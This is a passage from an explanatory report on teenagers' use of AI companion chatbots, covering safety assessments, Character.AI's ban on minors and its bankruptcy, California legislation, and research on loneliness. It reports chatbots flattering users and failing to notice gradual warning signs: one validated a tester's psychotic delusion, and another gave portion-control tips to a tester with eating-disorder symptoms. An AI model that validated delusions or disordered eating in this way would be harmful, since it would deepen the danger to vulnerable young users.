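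Raine's death also exposed a gap in the April advice, since a rule against companion apps would not have kept him off ChatGPT. In September 2025 Torney told senators that general-purpose chatbots count as companions when people use them for emotional support. In November Common Sense Media and Brainstorm published an assessment of four of them: ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI.

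Darja Djordjevic, a psychiatrist and Brainstorm fellow who co-wrote the assessment, describes the method in the slides for a talk, *Between a Bot and a Hard Place*. The researchers used teen accounts with the protections switched on and simulated conversations about 13 mental health conditions common in teenagers, including anxiety, depression and ADHD. Some tests consisted of one clear statement, while others ran over many messages. They judged whether a chatbot recognised possible danger and took reasonable steps to prevent it, and rated its safety and helpfulness separately.

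The chatbots did fairly well when testers plainly mentioned self-harm or suicidal thoughts in a single statement. They expressed concern and gave details of crisis services, and Djordjevic credits them with significant improvement. In longer conversations, however, they often missed signs of psychosis, mania, eating disorders and self-harm that emerged gradually. One tester described symptoms of psychosis and later claimed to have built a tool that predicted the future. Gemini called the idea "incredibly intriguing" and asked how the tool worked. When a tester who heard the voice of God in shadows worried that an "evil teacher" would steal the tool, Meta AI gave advice on intellectual property. Another tester with symptoms of an eating disorder received tips on portion control.

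Torney told the Senate that chatbots miss warning signs in longer conversations because a model has limited working memory, and the growing conversation pushes the safety instructions out of it. The tests don't establish this, because the longer conversations were also less explicit, and the chatbots may have missed the signs because hints are harder to recognise than plain statements. The practical concern is the same either way, since a troubled teenager may well hint before saying anything outright. Djordjevic's slides give examples but no failure rates, a weakness they share with the April tests.

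Djordjevic told Marketplace that sycophancy was the chief risk. Her slides also describe a problem specific to general-purpose chatbots, which is that teenagers and parents may assume they are as good at mental health as they are at homework. The November findings therefore fit Vasan's points about validation and delayed care much better than her point about simulated intimacy.

The assessment advised teenagers not to use chatbots for emotional support, and companies to switch that use off until they had redesigned it. Djordjevic's preliminary results from later tests of purpose-built mental health apps were more varied. Two apps supplied through institutions, Alongside and Sonar, were rated "Low" and "Minimal" risk. Four others were rated "Unacceptable", including Therabot, the therapy chatbot that had reduced adults' symptoms in a randomised trial. That rating does not contradict the trial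 result, because a product can help adults in a supervised trial and still lack the safeguards that assessors want for children.

### Character.AI shuts out teenagers

Character.AI announced in late October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s on 25 November, though they could still make videos and other content with their characters. BBC News' *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots* reported that the company cited feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents, and promised new age checks. Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, thought the company was acting before regulators forced it to.

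Many teenagers were upset. One wrote on Reddit about crying for days, according to Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* (2025), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Vasan told the Journal that trouble logging off "doesn't mean something is wrong with the teen" but "means the tech worked exactly as designed".

The first half of that comment is sensible to tell a distressed teenager, who might otherwise feel ashamed, but the second half goes beyond the evidence. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said the company had seen teenagers using its chatbots for hours at a time, so it knew about the heavy use, but that doesn't prove it designed the product to make leaving hard. Grief at losing a companion isn't enough to establish emotional dependency either, because dependency also involves crowding out other support. One teenager told the Journal that they turned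 to the app for comfort when friends and a therapist weren't available.

These attachments were so strong that the ban itself was a risk. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the ban but warned in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* that some teenagers might feel as if "their best friend just died". She said that some suicidal behaviour had followed such abrupt losses, and asked California's public health department to alert parents. Setzer's mother had taken away his phone as a punishment before he died, and she later saw his despondency as a mixture of withdrawal and grief.

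Character.AI had tried to ease the change with advance notice, a two-hour daily limit and lists of mental health resources. Torney wanted a more gradual withdrawal, help reaching clinicians, and guidance for parents on recognising dependence. His criticism is fair even if the ban was right, because an age limit protects teenagers who haven't started using the chatbots, but those already attached to them need help to stop.

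### California's laws and the sale of Character.AI

On 13 October 2025, before the ban, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stricter of California's two main proposals, AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act, which Common Sense Media had sponsored. The final version would have stopped companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or hold sexually explicit conversations, among other harms. Newsom wrote that restrictions this broad might unintentionally ban minors from using conversational AI altogether, and that teenagers needed to learn to use it safely.

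Newsom had a point about how the bill would work, since no developer can guarantee that a language model will never produce a harmful reply. For companion apps, a ban is roughly what Common Sense Media wanted. The objection is much stronger for general-purpose chatbots, which teenagers also use for schoolwork, but a law that exempted them would not have covered Raine's case.

The same day, Newsom signed Steve Padilla's bill, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. It requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and to tell users they are talking to AI if they might reasonably think otherwise. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by violations can sue. The crisis procedures address the failures alleged in the Setzer and Raine cases, but reminders that a chatbot is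 artificial would do little about the attachment Vasan describes.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In December it announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for the service with a bid of more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). A Disney affiliate offered $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Both deals still needed court approval, with hearings due on 7 and 8 December. Smirks and Pangs plans to keep the service running for existing users, but it will not receive the accounts or data of anyone under 18.

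## Do companions ease loneliness? The counterargument and the evidence to 2026

The main argument for letting teenagers use AI companions is that many teenagers are lonely. Common Sense Media itself noted in its April 2025 assessment that young Americans are almost twice as likely as those over 65 to report feeling lonely, and that people aged 15 to 24 spent only 40 minutes a day with friends in person by 2020, down from 150.

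Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) report in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* that two-thirds of people with a known mental disorder never seek professional help. Basic conversation with a companion is usually free and available at any hour, and it doesn't become school gossip. If a law takes companions away, teenagers with close friends and a therapist lose little, but those with neither may lose their only confidant. For them, it is fair to compare a companion with having nobody to talk to.

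Teenagers themselves give similar reasons. In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a survey for Common Sense Media, Robb and Mann (2025) asked those who used companions why they did so. Constant availability was cited by 17%, not being judged by 14%, and being able to say things they wouldn't tell friends or family by 12%. The teenager who missed Character.AI after it banned minors had also valued its availability.

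Scholastic Upfront's *Is A.I. Really Your Friend?* describes a slightly older user, MJ Cocking, who was 20, on the autism spectrum and struggling socially at college. Groups overstimulated her, so she vented about her studies to a Character.AI version of Donatello, the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtle.

Elizabeth Englander, a psychologist who studies bullying, writes in Scientific American's *Teens Are Flocking to AI Chatbots. Is this Healthy?* that companions may help teenagers who are isolated or struggling to make friends, and may let them practise conversation. But she also thinks teenagers with poor social skills may be particularly vulnerable to a harmful companion.

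### The Harvard experiments

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) is one of two papers that companion developers often cite. It reports a set of studies led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who later led the research on manipulative goodbyes.

In one experiment, adults with an average age of 41 spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. They answered a short loneliness questionnaire before and after, with items such as "I feel left out". Average loneliness fell by 6.8 points after the chatbot conversation and 7.1 points after the human one, about a quarter of a standard deviation each. Loneliness rose by 4.9 points among those who did nothing. The YouTube group's drop of 3.1 points could have been due to chance.

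The result supports the claim that talking to a chatbot is better for loneliness than being alone, since 15 minutes alone left people lonelier. It doesn't show that a chatbot is as good as a friend, because the human partner was a stranger doing the same paid task. The groups were also small, with 54 people talking to a chatbot and 46 to a person.

A second experiment lasted a week, and 922 people with an average age of 40 completed it. Of these, 314 talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day, and a control group of 362 only reported how lonely they felt. The rest predicted how lonely they would feel if they used a companion. Averaged over the week, the companion users' loneliness score was 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it. Their scores after chatting were lower than the control group's overall, and clearly lower on four of the seven days.

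But the relief doesn't seem to have built up over time. The companion users averaged 36.6 before chatting, no better than the control group, which averaged 37.1 on the second day and 33.1 on the fifth. Loneliness declined over the week in both groups, perhaps because people found the daily questions caring. Most likely, each chat helped for a while, but most of the benefit was gone by the next day.

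The researchers built their own chatbot for these experiments, so they had no subscription to sell and no commercial reason to delay users who said goodbye. The experiments therefore show what a friendly chatbot can do, but commercial companions may have different effects. User reviews of commercial apps are encouraging but weaker evidence. Nearly 20% of Replika's App Store reviews mentioned loneliness, and 89% of those were positive, though lonely people may rate the app more generously.

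De Freitas and colleagues also compared an empathetic companion with an assistant that showed no empathy. Feeling heard explained more of the relief from loneliness than the chatbot's conversational skill. This complicates Vasan's argument, because the simulated empathy she worries about appears to be much of what makes a companion comforting.

### The Replika survey

In the other study, Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students in late 2021. All were at least 18 and had used Replika for more than a month. On a standard scale, 90% scored as lonely, and 43% as severely or very severely lonely.

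Some 63% of the students described at least one benefit, such as companionship, something like therapy or a positive change in their lives. Thirty students, or 3%, said without being asked that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One called it "solely responsible for me not taking my own life". Among the other students, 23% said Replika had encouraged their contact with other people and 8% said it had replaced that contact, though most said neither.

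Thirty such accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but they are people's own explanations of why they survived, and nobody can know what they would have done without the app. The survey also left out anyone who had quit Replika within a month, and the researchers warn of selection bias. Neither the survey nor the lawsuits can show whether Replika prevents more suicides than it contributes to.

Replika in 2021 also had safeguards that many later companions lacked. Clinical psychologists had written scripts for common therapeutic exchanges, and the app immediately referred users who mentioned depression, abuse or suicidal thoughts to human help. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* suggests the benefit came indirectly, from easing loneliness and helping users manage their emotions. It also cites a test of 29 commercial chatbots in which none responded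 adequately to a crisis, and concludes that chatbots' results depend on whether developers design them for clinical use.

The 3% figure has since appeared in discussions of teenagers. Englander cites it in an article for parents without mentioning that every participant was an adult.

### The "shaky ground" reply

In its April 2025 assessment, Common Sense Media says that claims that companions relieve loneliness and prevent self-harm "rest on shaky ground". It objects that the longer Harvard experiment lasted only a week, whereas most credible studies of loneliness over time last years. It adds that loneliness fell most on the first day and that the control group followed a similar pattern. It also points out that the Replika app in the 2021 survey did not initiate intimate relationships, while its own testers found that the current app initiated or at least invited them almost immediately.

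The point about Replika is strong, because the aspect of the product that concerned the assessors had changed. The point about the control group is only partly right. The similar decline counts against a lasting benefit, but people were still less lonely after a chat than the control group was. Surprisingly, the criticism omits the participants' age, which is the biggest obstacle to applying either study to a 14-year-old.

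The assessors wrote that Character.AI might ease loneliness, encourage creativity and give teenagers a safe place to raise subjects they weren't ready to discuss with anyone they knew. But they objected that its companions would also take up almost any other subject or role, so a teenager could not get the benefits without the risks. They suggested that a standard assistant might be less risky to confide in. That advice looks less safe after Adam Raine's death and the assessors' own November tests.

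### Effects over weeks and months

The assessors cited a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab as evidence against the Harvard result. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults, with an average age of 40, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and one type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

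On average, participants ended the trial very slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and became more emotionally dependent on it. Common Sense Media quoted these results and added in brackets that participants were using ChatGPT "as a social AI companion", but the researchers instructed only about a third of them to discuss personal topics. Participants also chose how long to chat beyond the minimum, so lonelier people may have talked for longer, although the analysis allowed for how lonely they were at the start.

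The randomized comparisons are better evidence of cause and effect, and they don't fully support either side. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but also less dependent. At the same level of use, the engaging voice led to less loneliness and dependence than text did, so emotional expressiveness was not harmful in itself. Among these adults, older participants became slightly more dependent than younger ones. This finding can't be extended to 14-year-olds, but it doesn't support the idea that vulnerability simply declines with age.

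Two later studies of adults suggest that loneliness and chatbot use may reinforce each other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When people used social chatbots more, they later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection. So there is fairly good evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots, and weaker evidence that chatbots then make them lonelier.

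The other study bears on the claim that companions help people with the least support. Researchers in Diyi Yang's lab at Stanford found that users with few social ties who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) identifies the platform as Character.AI. The finding doesn't prove that companions harmed these users, who may have sought support because they were already unhappy. But if companions were a good substitute for friends, one would hope to see higher well-being in this group.

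The evidence on teenagers comes from surveys rather than trials. A University of Ottawa team surveyed 39,761 students in grades 4 to 12 across four Ontario school boards between May 2025 and March 2026. The university reports that one in five had used AI for emotional needs, and that these students were significantly more likely to have serious emotional problems, feel isolated and doubt that they mattered to others. In its headline, the university says such use "may signal" distress, which is a sensible reading. A parent who discovers such use has a reason to ask what is wrong, whether or not the chatbot is part of the cause.

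The evidence from adults supports the claim that companions briefly relieve loneliness, but it also gives some reason to worry about heavy use over longer periods. None of these studies randomly assigned teenagers to use a companion or go without one, so applying either finding to teenagers is still an extrapolation.

### The survey of 1,060 teenagers

Common Sense Media's survey gives the fullest picture of how teenagers were using companions when Vasan began to speak publicly. In April and May 2025, the research organisation NORC questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. The main results from Robb and Mann were:

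| Subject | Result | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Use of companions | 72% ever; 52% at least a few times a month; 13% daily | All 1,060 |
| Social uses | 33% in total: conversation practice 18%, emotional support 12%, role-play 12%, friendship 9%, romance 8% | All 1,060 |
| Seen as a tool or program | 46% | All 1,060 |
| Trust in companions' advice | 23% trust it, 27% somewhat, 50% don't | All 1,060 |
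| Conversations compared with those with friends | 67% less satisfying, 21% about the same, 10% more satisfying | All 1,060 |
| Time spent | 80% more with friends, 13% equal, 6% more with companions | 758 users |
| Took something serious to a companion instead of a person | 33%: once or twice 17%, occasionally 12%, frequently 4% | 758 users |
| Felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did | 34% | 758 users |
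| Used social skills practised with a companion in real life | 39% | 758 users |
| Shared personal information | 24% | 758 users |

Most users spent far more time with friends than with companions, and their most common reasons for using a companion were entertainment (30%) and curiosity (28%). No more than 7% said that it helped them feel less lonely. These findings weaken both the fear that companions are replacing friends and the claim that teenagers widely depend on them for relief from loneliness.

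Common Sense Media's press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), was more alarming than the survey results. In it, chief executive James Steyer described "a generation that's replacing human connection with machines", but Robb and Mann concluded that most teenagers treat companions pragmatically and do not use them as substitutes for people. The summary on Common Sense Media's page for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) also overstates a result. It says that a third of teenagers have chosen companions over people for serious conversations, but the correct figure is a third of companion users, or about 24% of all teenagers.

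Still, the 6% of users who spend more time with a companion than with friends are about 45 people in the sample, but nationally they would be a great many teenagers. Those who take serious matters to a companion could be avoiding a parent who would help, or could be disclosing the problem for the first time. The survey didn't cover what the companion replied or whether they later spoke to a person. Younger teenagers were also more likely to trust companions' advice (27% of those aged 13 and 14, against 20% of those aged 15 to 17). That fits Vasan's concern about immaturity, though the gap is modest.

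The 72% figure may be too high. Michael Robb, who led the survey, told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers may have confused companions with ordinary chatbots, although the questionnaire defined the term. It also deliberately counted ChatGPT or Claude when people used them as companions. In the autumn, Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) asked a narrower question and found that 12% of American teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. The same share in Robb and Mann's survey used companions for emotional support. The 12% figure is a better guide than 72% to how many teenagers confide in a chatbot.

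### What Vasan concedes, and the companion Vasan would accept

In August 2025, Sanford asked Vasan whether companions could benefit children and teenagers. Vasan said there was "anecdotal evidence of benefits" among users in general, including relief from loneliness, depression and anxiety, and better communication skills. Vasan wanted more studies before deciding whether the apps were suitable for children, given the harm already documented. "I expect that with time we will see more benefits and more harms," Vasan said.

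The word "anecdotal" understates the evidence for adults, because the Harvard experiments had already measured short-term relief against control groups, but it is about right for teenagers. Vasan's answer is that evidence should come first, consistent with the earlier comparison to drug approval, and this makes Vasan's position less absolute than it sounded in April. While that evidence is missing, any lonely teenager whom a companion would have helped goes without that help, and nobody knows how many there are. Supervised trials with teenagers could still go ahead in the meantime, and they are the studies needed to meet Vasan's condition.

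Vasan had already proposed a safer companion in a Mashable article, reposted in May 2025 on Creative Collaboration's *AI companions for teens* (2025) page. The companion would use language models suited to a young user's stage of development and act more like a coach than a replacement friend or romantic partner. It would also give regular "reality checks", reminding the user that it isn't real. Vasan said that some platforms had become better at recognising suicidal thoughts but also needed to detect less obvious signs of psychosis, depression and mania.

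The coach is the most promising part of the proposal. It would remove the romance but still let users practise a skill and then try it with people, as 39% of companion users reported doing. Better detection would address the failure that Common Sense Media and Brainstorm found in long conversations that November. In that later assessment, Common Sense Media (2025) wanted chatbots to hand teenagers with mental health concerns over to human care quickly.

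The reality checks are harder to defend, since Vasan thinks teenagers already know that companions aren't real. A more reserved manner may not help either. Fang and colleagues instructed the neutral voice in their trial to sound more professional, but its heavy users socialised less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text. A less warm coach might also make users feel less heard, and feeling heard eased loneliness in the Harvard experiments. Developers would have to test whether the practice makes up for that.

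Any product for teenagers also depends on knowing who is a teenager. Karen Mansfield of the Oxford Internet Institute told Mashable that regulating the product would be better in the long run than regulating its users. She argued that adults' harmful exchanges with AI, such as role-play involving minors, can affect young people indirectly by making such behaviour seem normal.

OpenAI has since moved some way towards Vasan's idea with ChatGPT for Teens, a mode that switches on when ChatGPT knows or suspects the user is under 18. It limits how human the chatbot may pretend to be and expands parental controls. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky say separate experiences for minors are the right direction but ask for evidence that the protections work.

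By 2026, Vasan was also advising clinicians whose patients already used companions. According to its description, Stanford Medcast's *Your Patient Talks to an AI Every Night*, an interview with Vasan, offers guidance on "what's helping, what's worrisome, and when reliance may become concerning". This is more practical than a call to keep children away, but a doctor can advise against a product and still help patients who use it. Common Sense Media's *AI & Teen Well-Being*, a panel at its 2026 summit, brought together the team behind the risk assessments and someone working on child safety policy at OpenAI to discuss how AI could improve children's lives. Neither description mentions a change in the advice on companions for under-18s, and both are compatible with what Vasan said in 2025 about building better companions.
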